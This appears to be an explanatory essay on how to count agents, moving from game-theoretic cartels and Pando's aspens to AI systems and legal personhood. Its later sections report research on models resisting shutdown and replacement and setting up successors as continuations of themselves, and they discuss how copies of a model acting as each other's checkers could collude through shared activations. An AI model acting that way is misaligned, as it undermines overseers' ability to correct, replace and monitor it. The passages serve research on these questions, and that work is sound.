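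Economists routinely model a household or a firm as a single agent. Some also model one person as several "selves" with different aims. Both practices seem to conflict with methodological individualism, the doctrine that we should explain social events by what individual people do and the beliefs and desires that motivate them. Newton replies that there is no conflict if a firm can have intentions, or at least acts as though it does.

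His example is a firm with two partners, Alice and Bob. Sometimes they decide together and aim to maximise the firm's profits, and sometimes each decides alone and pursues their own interests. Colm, who has to deal with them, knows that they are partners but not how they are making decisions today, so he doesn't know whether he faces one agent or two.

### When everyone knows who the players are

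Game theorists usually predict what players will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. A strategy can be "mixed", meaning the player picks an action at random with fixed probabilities. Nash proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium.

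We have to decide who the players are before we can look for an equilibrium. Nash assumed that each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". His longest example is a three-person poker game, and he thought poker was an obvious application of the theory because the ethics of fair play forbid the players to cooperate. If two of the three had agreed to share their winnings, the third would be playing a different game, possibly without knowing it.

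The three players are now firms. They choose simultaneously how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. Production costs nothing. Economists call this Cournot competition, and the features listed in Wikipedia's *Cournot competition* include a fixed number of firms and no collusion.

If one firm produces *x* and its rivals produce *R* between them, its profit is *x* × (1 − *x* − *R*). The profit is zero when *x* is 0 or 1 − *R*, and highest halfway between, at *x* = (1 − *R*)/2. In equilibrium all three firms produce the same amount, so *R* is 2*x*. Then *x* = (1 − 2*x*)/2, which gives *x* = 1/4. Together the firms produce 0.75, the price is 0.25, and each earns 0.0625.

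### When they don't

In games where players lack information, theorists describe everything the players might be unsure about as a "state of the world". Each player knows only that the true state is one of a certain set. The uncertainty is usually about payoffs, but Newton adds uncertainty about who the agents are. In his model, each state partitions the individuals into agents, so everyone belongs to exactly one agent. Each agent tries to maximise its payoff, which for a one-person agent is that person's own payoff. People always know which agent they belong to, and the members of a collective agent (several individuals who decide as one) share what they know.

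An agency equilibrium assigns a strategy to every agent that might exist, so that in each state, no agent that exists there can raise its expected payoff by changing its own strategy. When Alice and Bob decide together, Alice doesn't have to do what is best for her, because she isn't a separate agent in that state. If every agent in every state is a single person, the definition reduces to the ordinary Nash equilibrium for players with incomplete information.

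Newton proves that an agency equilibrium always exists when the numbers of states, individuals and actions are finite. He treats each possible agent, together with what it would know, as a player in a larger game and applies Nash's theorem to that game. If any two of the three firms might form a cartel, the larger game has six players (three lone firms and three pairs), though at most three exist at once.

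### What a suspicious firm produces

The three-firm example has four states. Either there is no cartel, or one of the three possible pairs has formed one, and each pair does so with the same probability *p*. Firms in a cartel know about it. A firm on its own can't tell whether the other two are a cartel or are also on their own.

Let *r* be the probability that a lone firm assigns to a cartel between its rivals. The firm knows it isn't in a cartel, so it can rule out two of the four states, which gives *r* = *p*/(1 − 2*p*). If all four states are equally likely, *p* is 1/4 and *r* is 1/2.

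The equilibrium output *x* of a lone firm then follows in a few steps:

1. A cartel maximises its members' joint profit, so it behaves like one firm facing one rival. Its joint output is *c* = (1 − *x*)/2.
2. The lone firm expects its rivals to produce *c* with probability *r*. With probability 1 − *r* they are separate, and then they are in the same position as the lone firm and produce 2*x*. On average it expects *R* = *r*(1 − *x*)/2 + 2(1 − *r*)*x*.
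3. Its best output is again (1 − *R*)/2, so 2*x* = 1 − *r*(1 − *x*)/2 − 2(1 − *r*)*x*.
4. Doubling both sides and collecting the terms in *x* gives *x*(8 − 5*r*) = 2 − *r*, and therefore *x* = (2 − *r*)/(8 − 5*r*).

| Lone firm's suspicion, *r* | Its output | Total output if all three are separate | Total output if the other two are a cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
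| 1/2 | 0.273 | 0.818 | 0.636 |
| Close to 1 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.667 |

A firm that suspects its rivals are a cartel produces more because it expects them to produce less, leaving more of the market to it. Each member of a cartel takes into account that its extra output would lower the price its partner gets, which a separate firm ignores.

Suppose *r* is 1/2 and there is no cartel. All three firms reason in the same way, and together they produce 0.818 instead of 0.75. The price falls from 0.25 to 0.18, and each firm earns about 21 per cent less. Customers and costs are unchanged, so the firms earn less only because each thinks that its two rivals might be one agent. None of them has reasoned badly, since a firm that puts the probability of a cartel at one half should expect there to be no cartel half the time. If all three were almost certain that there was a cartel, they would drive the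 price almost to zero.

*Collusion constrained equilibrium* (2018) points out that research on collusion in auctions assumes that outsiders behave the same with a cartel in the industry as they would without one. This assumption is half true in this example. The lone firm produces 0.273 whether or not its rivals have formed a cartel, because it can't tell, but it would produce only 0.25 if it knew that cartels were impossible.

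The lone firm's uncertainty also affects what the members of an actual cartel earn. If the lone firm knows about the cartel, it produces 0.333 and each member earns about 0.056, less than the 0.0625 each would earn if all three firms competed openly. If it thinks there is only an even chance of a cartel, each member earns about 0.066, so two firms can gain from forming a cartel when their rival is unsure whether they have.

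### High or Low

A false suspicion can also leave everyone better off. In Newton's next example, three people each choose High or Low without seeing the others' choices. Anyone who matches at least one other person gets 2 for High or 1 for Low, and anyone who matches nobody gets nothing. Everyone would prefer that all three choose High. But all three choosing Low is also a Nash equilibrium, because a person who switched to High alone would get nothing.

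Games of this kind, known as Hi-Lo, are a long-standing problem for the theory because the bad outcome is so easy to avoid. Brown (2019), in *An intersubjective model of agency for game theory*, attributes the problem to the reasoning itself and argues that a player who looks for the best reply to the others' choices is reasoning one-sidedly about a mutual situation. Newton keeps best-reply reasoning but lets the players be uncertain about who they are playing against.

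As before, any pair might turn out to be a single agent, and a pair that decides together will choose High. A person on his own gives probability *r* to the other two being such a pair. If he picks Low, he gets at most 1 − *r* on average, because Low earns nothing when the other two have agreed on High. If he picks High, he gets at least 2*r*. High is therefore better whenever 2*r* > 1 − *r*, or *r* > 1/3. Above that point, the equilibrium in which lone players choose Low disappears, and they all choose High even in the state where nobody has agreed on anything.

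The suspicion has to be fairly strong. For *r* to reach 1/3, each pair must form with probability 1/5, so some pair would act together on three occasions out of five.

### How a tiny doubt can spread

A very small suspicion has little effect in either example. At *r* = 0.01, three separate firms produce 0.751 instead of 0.75, and it is still an equilibrium for everyone to choose Low when alone. But Newton also gives a game in which an arbitrarily small chance that players are acting together changes what all of them do.

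He adapts it from Kajii and Morris's *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (1997). They call an equilibrium robust if adding slight uncertainty about payoffs always leaves the game with an equilibrium close to it. Some equilibria are not robust even though any player who changed strategy alone would do worse. In the adapted game, the payoffs are certain and the only uncertainty is about who the agents are.

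Three players stand in a ring. Each shows heads or tails and wants to differ from the player before them. They can't all succeed. If the first shows heads and the second tails, the third has to show heads, which matches the first. A player can also stay out, or contribute to something that benefits the others. Contributing counts as showing heads, and it is always worse for the individual than staying out. When the players are certainly separate, nobody contributes, and the only equilibrium is for everybody to stay out.

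The example then adds a rare state in which players decide together, and so contribute. Someone who thinks the previous player may be contributing should show tails. The next player should respond to tails with heads, the one after that should respond to heads with tails, and so on. In the agency equilibrium nobody ever stays out, however rare the joint decision is. This is possible because an event that is very unlikely in general can be quite likely given what a particular player has learned. That player reacts to it, players who can't rule out that he has this information react to him, and the reactions spread to states in which everyone decides alone. Newton chose the players' information to produce this result, so the example shows that a tiny doubt can have this effect, but not how often it does.

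### Describing a cartel and being wrong about one

Suppose an economist knows everything about two firms that fix their output together. She can describe them as one agent with two factories or as two agents bound by an agreement. If the second description includes the agreement, both descriptions predict the same output and price, and she can use whichever is easier to work with. Bosse and Treur had much the same choice when they described three ants as one animal.

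Whether the two firms fix their output together, however, doesn't depend on how anyone describes them. With *r* at 1/2, they produce 0.364 between them if they do and 0.545 if they don't, and the price is 0.36 in the first case and 0.18 in the second. It doesn't depend on the lone firm's suspicion either. That suspicion is a probability that the rivals decide jointly. If there were no fact about whether they do, a firm that was 90 per cent sure of a cartel could be no nearer the truth than one that was 10 per cent sure.

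This counts against Rachum's claim that no agent definition is correct or incorrect. An observer whose map shows the rivals as one agent when they are competing will expect a price twice as high as the real one. Even if the map is only a poor tool, it is poor because of how the rivals made their decisions, and they would have decided the same way without it. The economist's two descriptions of the cartel are still equally good, so the middle reading holds for maps that differ only in what is labelled one agent, but not for maps that differ on who is coordinating with whom.

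Newton builds the existence of such facts into his model without arguing for it. Courts have to look for them and don't always find a clear line. According to Harrington (2017), the main legal difficulty is to determine when firms share an understanding to raise prices or coordinate in some other way. In a United States case from 1939, one firm sent several others a letter with a plan to coordinate on price, and the letter made clear that they were all receiving it. In a case from 1980, an estate agent announced at a dinner with others in the trade that he was raising his commission from six to seven per cent. The firms in both cases managed to coordinate without giving each other any assurances.

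Whether the dinner guests became one agent that evening may be a matter of definition. The model allows only one agent or several, and real groups can fall in between. But there is a fact about whether the guests would have raised their commissions without the announcement, and that is what a client or competitor would want to know.

Communication gives this kind of partition a basis that doesn't depend on how anyone describes the players. In *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions* (2025), players belong to coalitions and can talk only within their own. Some partitions lead to better results for the players overall than either no communication or communication among everyone. If a modeller merely described the same players as three coalitions, without letting them talk, their results would not improve.

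### What the model leaves out

Individuals in Newton's model can belong to different agents in different states, but only to one at a time. He argues that this restriction loses nothing. If two agents controlled the same person's choice at once, they would have to agree on what she should do, or there might be no equilibrium. In an older concept, strong equilibrium, every possible group of players can act together at the same time, and in many games no set of strategies satisfies all the groups.

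That is a good argument about who controls a choice, but it doesn't cover every use of agent maps, which can include overlapping agents such as the Coca-Cola Company and the American people. Motives can overlap as well. *Team agency and conditional games* describes people as taking part in several levels of economic agency, one defined by what they want for themselves and another by what is good for the groups they identify with. A manager deciding how late to work may weigh her firm's profits against evenings with her family, and she doesn't obviously belong to just the firm or just the household. Newton's model can put her in the firm on some days and the household on others, but it can't put her in both while she decides.

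Calling several people one agent also leaves open what that agent wants. The cartel's payoff is the sum of its members' profits, but Newton's definition allows any collective payoff, even one that leads Alice and Bob to choose together something that each of them likes less. His alternative, Pareto agency equilibrium, uses only the members' own payoffs and requires that no collective agent could make one of its members better off without making another worse off.

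This requirement can leave a lot undecided. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. If they are separate agents, both defect. If they are one agent, they might both cooperate, but one might instead cooperate while the other defects, since any change from that outcome would hurt the defector. An observer who has correctly counted one agent still can't predict which of these outcomes it will choose.

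The model also assumes that members of a collective agent stick to the joint decision, which real cartels find hard. With *r* at 1/2, a cartel member that secretly raised its output from 0.182 to 0.273 would earn about 12 per cent more if no other firm reacted. *A Failed Cartel* (2026) describes collusion as inherently unstable for this reason, and studies markets in which one firm has left the cartel while the others continue to coordinate. In such a market, an outsider would have to judge which firms still belong to the cartel.

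The firms in the example also don't choose to form a cartel, because pairs come together with a fixed probability. In a model by the economist Reinhard Selten, each firm first decides whether to join the bargaining over a cartel, without knowing what the others have decided. He found that five firms is the dividing line between few and many in that model.

Beliefs about how other people will group can matter at this earlier stage too. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, consider an agreement among all the players and ask when some of them would leave it. A group thinking of leaving assigns probabilities to the ways everyone else might then be partitioned. These probabilities don't have to match what the others would do, whereas Newton's firms are right on average because they draw their beliefs from the true probabilities of the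 states. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that the group's beliefs can work as a rule of thumb, since the number of possible partitions soon becomes too large to think through.

Under their approach, if the three firms form one cartel and share the profit equally, each gets 1/12, or about 0.083. A firm that leaves gets 1/16 if the other two split up and 1/9 if they stay together. Leaving is more profitable only if the firm thinks the probability that the other two will stay together is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Its decision therefore depends on whether it expects to face one rival or two.

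## An aspen grove and a language model: one or many

Newton's model starts with three individual firms and covers only how they group into agents. For some living things, people don't agree on what the individuals are. Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah, has about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from a single root system. Kulveit (2025), in *The Pando Problem*, gives its weight as 6,600 tons, which by some estimates makes it the largest organism on Earth. But if you cut down one trunk, the others stay standing, so it also makes sense to call Pando 47,000 trees. Kulveit thinks that AI systems are at least as hard to count, and that people who study their safety often count them wrongly.

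### Counting aspens

*The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) lists some of the criteria biologists use to decide what is one individual, including shared genetic ancestry, a membrane around a set of chemical reactions, and being a unit of natural selection. Several of these criteria may give the same answer for Pando as it is now, so it helps to imagine changes to it.

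Suppose a gardener plants a cutting from Pando in another valley, and grafts a branch from an unrelated aspen onto one of Pando's trunks. (Kulveit asks about both cases.) Suppose also that one shoot has a mutation, and that the shoots growing from it spread faster than their neighbours. The criteria now disagree:

| What counts as one aspen | How the parts group | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that grew from the same seed | The grove, the mutant shoots and the cutting; the grafted branch | 2 |
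| All the living tissue in one connected piece | The grove, the mutant shoots and the grafted branch; the cutting | 2 |
| A lineage with inherited differences that selection can favour | The rest of the grove and the cutting; the mutant shoots; the grafted branch | 3 |
| A trunk that can fall by itself | Each trunk | About 47,000 |

Two botanists could agree that there are two aspens and still disagree about which parts belong to which, if one uses the genetic criterion and the other the physiological. Under the genetic criterion, the grove and the cutting are one aspen because they share ancestry, and the grafted branch is the other. Under the physiological criterion, the grove and the grafted branch are one aspen because they are connected, and the cutting is the other.

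Once a criterion is chosen, the answer doesn't depend on the botanist. A genetic test can show that two trunks came from different seeds, and digging can show that a root everyone thought was continuous has a gap in it. Different jobs also need different criteria. A forester estimating timber counts trunks. If a disease spreads through roots, she needs to know which trunks share roots. A breeder looking for a disease-resistant variety has only one candidate to test among the original 47,000 trunks.

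So far, Pando is much like Frege's pack of cards. But nobody argues about whether a card or a pack is the real unit, whereas biologists do argue about what the individual is, because they want to say what survives, adapts and evolves. Krakauer and colleagues describe cases that have some of the usual signs of an individual but lack others. A virus replicates and adapts, but it carries instructions for only a small fraction of the proteins needed to make another virus and relies on a host cell for the rest. In many ant species, most workers never reproduce. A human body contains roughly 30 trillion human cells and 37 trillion microbes. The researchers ask whether a colony or a virus might count as an individual only because people tend to see certain groupings, and they look for a way to find out.

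### Measuring individuality

Krakauer and colleagues propose that an individual is something that carries information from its past into its future. To apply this, you divide measurements taken over time into a system and its environment, then calculate how well the present state of each predicts the system's next state.

They measure this in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a piece of information that tells you the result in advance removes that bit. If *S* is the system's present state, *S′* its next state and *E* the environment's present state, there are three quantities:

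- *Organismal individuality*, *I*(*S′*; *S*), is how much uncertainty about *S′* you remove by learning *S*.
- *Colonial individuality*, *I*(*S′*; *S* | *E*), is how much you remove by learning *S* when you already know *E*.
- *Environmental determination*, *I*(*S′*; *E* | *S*), is how much you remove by learning *E* when you already know *S*.

Suppose the system and the environment are two switches, each equally likely to be up or down. In the first three rows below, their present positions are unrelated:

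| What the system does next | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays as it is | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| It copies the environment | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| It goes up if the two switches differ, and down if they match | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| It goes on matching an environment that never changes | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the third row, you can't predict anything about the system's next position from its current position alone, but you can predict it perfectly if you also know the environment's position. Krakauer and colleagues associate this pattern with microbes that regulate themselves through constant interaction with their surroundings. In the fourth row, you can predict the system's next position perfectly from its current one, but if you could already see the environment, you would learn nothing more by looking at the system. The team associates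 high organismal scores with well-adapted organisms, because these already contain a lot of information about where they live. The third system scores zero as an organism and the fourth scores zero as a colony, so anyone who asks which is "more of an individual" has to say which kind of individual they mean.

The measures can rank candidates without relying on membranes or genes, and they allow an individual to contain smaller individuals. They can't determine exactly where an individual ends, because Krakauer and colleagues show that the organismal and colonial scores never fall when you add more to the system. Take the two switches that Biehl's method, in the thesis described earlier, identified as separate. One switch that never moves carries one bit into the future, and the pair carries two, so the score rises even though the switches are independent. Krakauer's team says that finding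 a precise boundary would require a penalty for size. Researchers would have to choose that penalty, just as they already have to choose what to measure and over what period.

*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter version of the idea. A group of species is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything else makes the prediction worse. This rule draws a boundary, but it needs a score that can fall as the group grows. Searching for the best boundary can also take a very long time, because there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide *n* variables into a system and an environment, according to *A coarse-graining account of individuality*. That is 1,022 ways for ten variables, and a number with more than 14,000 digits if each of Pando's trunks is a variable.

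*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) points out that two exact copies can't be told apart by their content. You can still distinguish them by disturbing one, because this changes its future and not the other's. If you prune the cutting in the other valley, nothing happens to Pando. The same test works on copies of a computer program.

### From trunks to conversations

A language model is a program that produces text using billions of numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training. A company can run the same weights for a great many users at once. Kulveit observes that when we read that Reinhold Messner reached the summit of Everest, we don't ask whether it was his body, his mind or his motivation that got there, since they all went together. For an AI system, the corresponding things can separate. Kulveit suggests several candidates for "one AI":

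- a single conversation, whose apparent personality may be gone when it ends
- a set of weights, including every conversation that runs on them
- a model family, whose successive versions keep a name and a fairly consistent character
- a trained character, such as Anthropic's Claude

Weights and character can vary independently, much as ancestry and connection do in the altered grove. The weights that produce the polite character Claude could also produce a sneaky one, which Kulveit names Fraud. He expects that developers could reproduce a character fairly well by training a different model on enough examples of it. He also considers treating all of today's leading models as one loosely coordinated collective, because their developers train them in similar ways. He compares this collective to European colonisers, who transformed whole continents without a single plan. He claims only that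 thinking of "the AIs" this way may occasionally be useful.

Pando's trunks share roots, but two conversations that run on the same weights usually have no such connection. Typing a new sentence into one doesn't affect the other, so they count as two by the test of disturbing one copy. In this respect they are more like cuttings planted in separate valleys. But if an engineer changes the weights themselves, every later conversation changes. The result of the test therefore depends on what the experimenter disturbs.

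Kulveit thinks people make two opposite mistakes when they imagine AI systems as human individuals. They expect too much consistency between conversations, and they overlook ways in which separate conversations or models could act together. Some safety plans, for instance, set AI systems against each other as checks. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making your hands fence. A real fight is hard because whatever controls the left hand knows too much about the right. Such a safety plan could fail in the same way if the AI systems are enough alike to predict each other. This is only an analogy, and Kulveit says he is trying to improve people's intuitions. He advises checking whether a conclusion about AI safety still holds when you count the AIs differently.

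### Shared weights, shared context, shared reward

*Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* breaks the question into smaller ones that an engineer can answer. It takes two actions, such as two pieces of text, and asks what the processes behind them had in common. They may have used the same weights. They may have had the same context, which is the text the model has in front of it when it writes. Or, during training, they may have earned the same reward. The post describes three arrangements in which exactly one of these differs:

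| Arrangement | Weights | Context | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model plays the red, blue and green players in a game, and each player has its own score | Same | Same | Different |
| Claude and GPT take turns to reply, and their trainers reward them as a single player | Different | Same | Same |
| Two copies of GPT each work on half of a maths problem, and both earn a reward if the whole solution is right | Same | Different | Same |

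The game has one AI if you count by weights and three if you count by reward. Both answers are correct, and someone who knows how the game works can give either. In its August 2026 report, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents in one incident, and a reader could ask whether these were running processes, contexts or something else.

These differences matter because they affect how easily AI systems could work together against the people supervising them. Suppose a model writes some code and is then instructed, further down the same text, to check the code for security flaws. For both jobs, the model uses the intermediate numbers, called activations, that it computed while processing the earlier text. If those activations contain a signal that it is time to cheat, the signal can influence both the writing and the checking. Putting a new instruction for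 the checker at the very beginning of the text forces the model to compute the activations again, so the two jobs no longer share them. The weights and most of the text stay the same, so an engineer who counted only weights would not see that this arrangement is safer.

All these distinctions concern how people built and trained the systems. A reader of the post suggested adding another, "revealed identity", which is whether an AI treats another AI as itself. An AI system may be a perceiver too, and may have its own way of counting.

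### Telling a model what it is

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested whether a model's description of itself affects what it chooses. They gave each of five openly available models extra training on 1,200 short question-and-answer exchanges. The exchanges defined what the model's "I" refers to and said when that thing survives and when it ends. "I" could mean the weights, the running process, the model family, the model's goal or its preferences, and training each model on each definition separately produced 25 variants. Hao and Ho removed any wishes, intentions or value judgements from the exchanges.

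They then described situations to the models and asked them to choose among options, 64 times for most situations. In one, a maintainer wants to shut down the model, delete its weights and give its work to a replacement. The replacement is either an identical system running elsewhere or an unrelated one. Another question was simply whether an identical system is the model itself:

| What "I" means | Says an identical system is itself | Approves an identical replacement | Approves an unrelated replacement |
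|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| The weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| The family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| The goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| The preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| The running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The answers about identity are not very informative, because the training exchanges had more or less supplied them. The answers about replacement are more informative, because no exchange had said that ending is bad. The models trained to identify with their weights nevertheless rejected an unrelated replacement far more often than the original models did, and accepted an identical one more often. When Hao and Ho proposed changing only one thing, such as the weights or the goal, each variant became more likely to refuse the change that would end whatever it identified with. The increase ranged from 8 percentage points for the goal to 52 for the running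 process. Resistance to most of the other changes fell, so the training had not just made the models more resistant to change in general.

The same shutdown is therefore an ending for a model that counts by process, but no great loss for a model that counts by weights if a copy survives. If a model's answers show what it represents, this is good evidence for the weak reading, on which perceivers differ in what they represent. It gives no reason to think any of the five definitions is the correct one, since the same method installed all of them.

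Hao and Ho also report that some variants show a preference for copying themselves, but the evidence for this is weaker. The original models approved a pointless copy of their own system 15 per cent of the time, and the four kinds of variant that can exist in several places at once did so 42 to 53 per cent of the time. But these variants also sometimes approved copies of an unrelated system, which the original models never did. For each of the four, this general readiness to approve copies accounts for more than half of the increase in self-copying.

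In another test, the models chose how to set up a more capable successor. The original models almost always set it up to follow the human operator, but the variants that identified with their family, goal or preferences set it up as a continuation of themselves in 43 to 48 per cent of cases. The models made all these choices in imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho trained each variant only once. They don't claim that a model would act this way if it had the chance.

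### Which AI did it?

A court can ask a human defendant for her name, but *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imagined case in 2030 in which nobody knows whom to ask. A man taps "Yes" when an app offers to improve his wifi. A Claude agent then starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a GPT service and sends some small, cheap Qwen models to look at nearby networks. His Alexa and an outside mapping service join in. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs name a version of Claude that nobody recognises, and the Qwen models no longer exist. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib ask how many AI actors there were. Even the original Claude agent and its seventeen known copies could be one agent or eighteen.

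They divide the problem in two. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human who can answer for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity separates the AI agents themselves, so that the law can give each one a reason to behave. They argue that thin identity isn't enough, because a person who uses an AI agent can't foresee or watch everything it does. If a Walmart employee went on a killing spree, it would be strange if the law could punish only Walmart. The employee knows what he is planning and can stop himself more easily than any manager can.

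Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, in their argument about thick identity. Anna gets the blame whichever twin does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law needs to treat them as two agents. Suppose instead each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes and go to prison while Betty carries on with their plans. To deter these twins, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law has to count agents according to the structure of their goals, or the count will fail.

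The right count therefore depends on facts about the agents that are hard to discover. Two copies may pursue different goals even when they behave alike, and researchers can't yet read a model's goals from its weights. An agent may also persist while its owner replaces its weights, instructions and memory one after another.

The same uncertainty affects developers' promises to their models. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues note that the promise will work only if such a model is trying to preserve its weights. They cite tests by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown did so more often after reading that they were the only copy. They take this to suggest that some models care about their copies. But the models may also have been responding to a more dramatic prompt.

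### Counting companies instead

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid most of these questions with a new kind of company, the "A-corp". Humans own it and have to register as its owners, but AI systems run it. It can hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. To act for the company, an AI needs a digital key, and it can pass on limited permissions to other AIs. In the wifi example, one copy of Claude might be allowed to look at network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. Anything an AI does with the company's credentials counts as the company's act. A court can follow the record of permissions back to a company and its owner without deciding whether the AI that acted on Monday is the same AI that acted on Tuesday.

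This deals with thin identity by keeping better records. The case for thick identity depends on a prediction. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and under the proposal they would hold these through A-corps. An AI managing an A-corp would have a strong reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since others might waste or steal the A-corp's resources. A-corps that shared control with the wrong AIs would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with consistent goals and to take care not to lose their resources in lawsuits.

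The prediction is plausible but untested, and the problem of the twins could recur with companies. If two A-corps had the same goals, one could take all the legal risks while the other kept the money. Arbel and colleagues respond to a similar worry by noting that each new company costs money to register and fund, and that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital. That would make the trick more expensive, though perhaps not enough to deter it. The proposal also does less about AIs that act without credentials, which can't sign contracts but can still log in to a router with a default password.

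### Personhood in pieces

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) that communities confer personhood rather than discover it. They describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities can split. On this view, a community could let an AI system sign contracts and be sued, but not vote, without first settling whether it is conscious.

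Leibo and colleagues give two existing examples. In maritime law, a court can arrest a ship. Its owner may be abroad or hidden behind several companies, so the claim is against the ship itself, and the court can sell the ship if nobody comes forward to pay. In New Zealand, the Whanganui River became a legal person in 2017. The law describes the river as a living and indivisible whole and an ancestor of the local Māori, and concerns what people owe the river. Leibo and colleagues think the ship is a good model for an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If the AI causes harm, a court could seize its money or its software.

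We still need to count after splitting the bundle. Leibo and colleagues say that a person in their sense has to be "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and hold it to its obligations. A body and a name make a human addressable, and registration does the same for a company. An AI might have an entry in a register or a cryptographic address. But different obligations could presumably belong to different units. A licence to give medical advice might apply to a set of weights, because a dangerous error in one conversation is likely to appear in others. A debt might belong to one long-running agent with its own account.

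Leibo and colleagues seem to leave the choice of unit much freer than Arbel's team does. Much of this difference comes from what each group wants the law to achieve. Courts arrest a ship because its value can compensate the victim, so it doesn't matter that the ship has no goals. Deterrence works only if whatever decides to cause harm also stands to lose by it. Leibo and colleagues ask which description is useful, and they could agree that a law meant to deter the twins is useless if it treats them as the wrong number of agents.

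### Why not just pick a unit?

A lawmaker might object that none of this matters, because a statute can define its terms. Traffic laws define "vehicle" without first settling the philosophical question of what a vehicle is. A statute could likewise define one AI as one set of weights, and a tester could count each run of a program as one agent.

Agreeing on how to count is often enough. Arbel and colleagues complain that a California law requires developers to assess whether a model might escape their control without specifying how to attribute an escape when millions of copies are running. For a duty to report, the legislature could specify that every copy counts as the model, so the developer would have to report an escape by any of them. Similarly, a tester measuring how often a program solves a problem can count each run as one attempt, as long as everyone comparing the results does the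 same.

Choosing what counts as one agent isn't enough when the result depends on how the AI system behaves towards things outside that unit. Suppose a tester defines an agent as one deployment and asks models whether they will accept being shut down and replaced. If an identical copy is always running elsewhere, Hao and Ho's weights variants will agree 74 per cent of the time, and the tester may report that they mostly accept shutdown. The figure falls to 18 per cent when the replacement is unrelated. The tester applied a clear definition correctly, but it didn't account for whether an identical copy would keep running, which changed the models' answers. A company could make the same mistake if it appoints one copy of a model to supervise another and records them as two independent employees.

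A legal definition can sometimes create the unity it assumes. If a court made Anna and Betty pay their fines from a joint account, it could treat them as one agent even if the sisters cared nothing for each other. Betty would lose money by breaking the law, and Anna would have a reason to watch her. An A-corp would affect the AIs that run it in much the same way. But the court would also be taking Anna's money for things only Betty had done.
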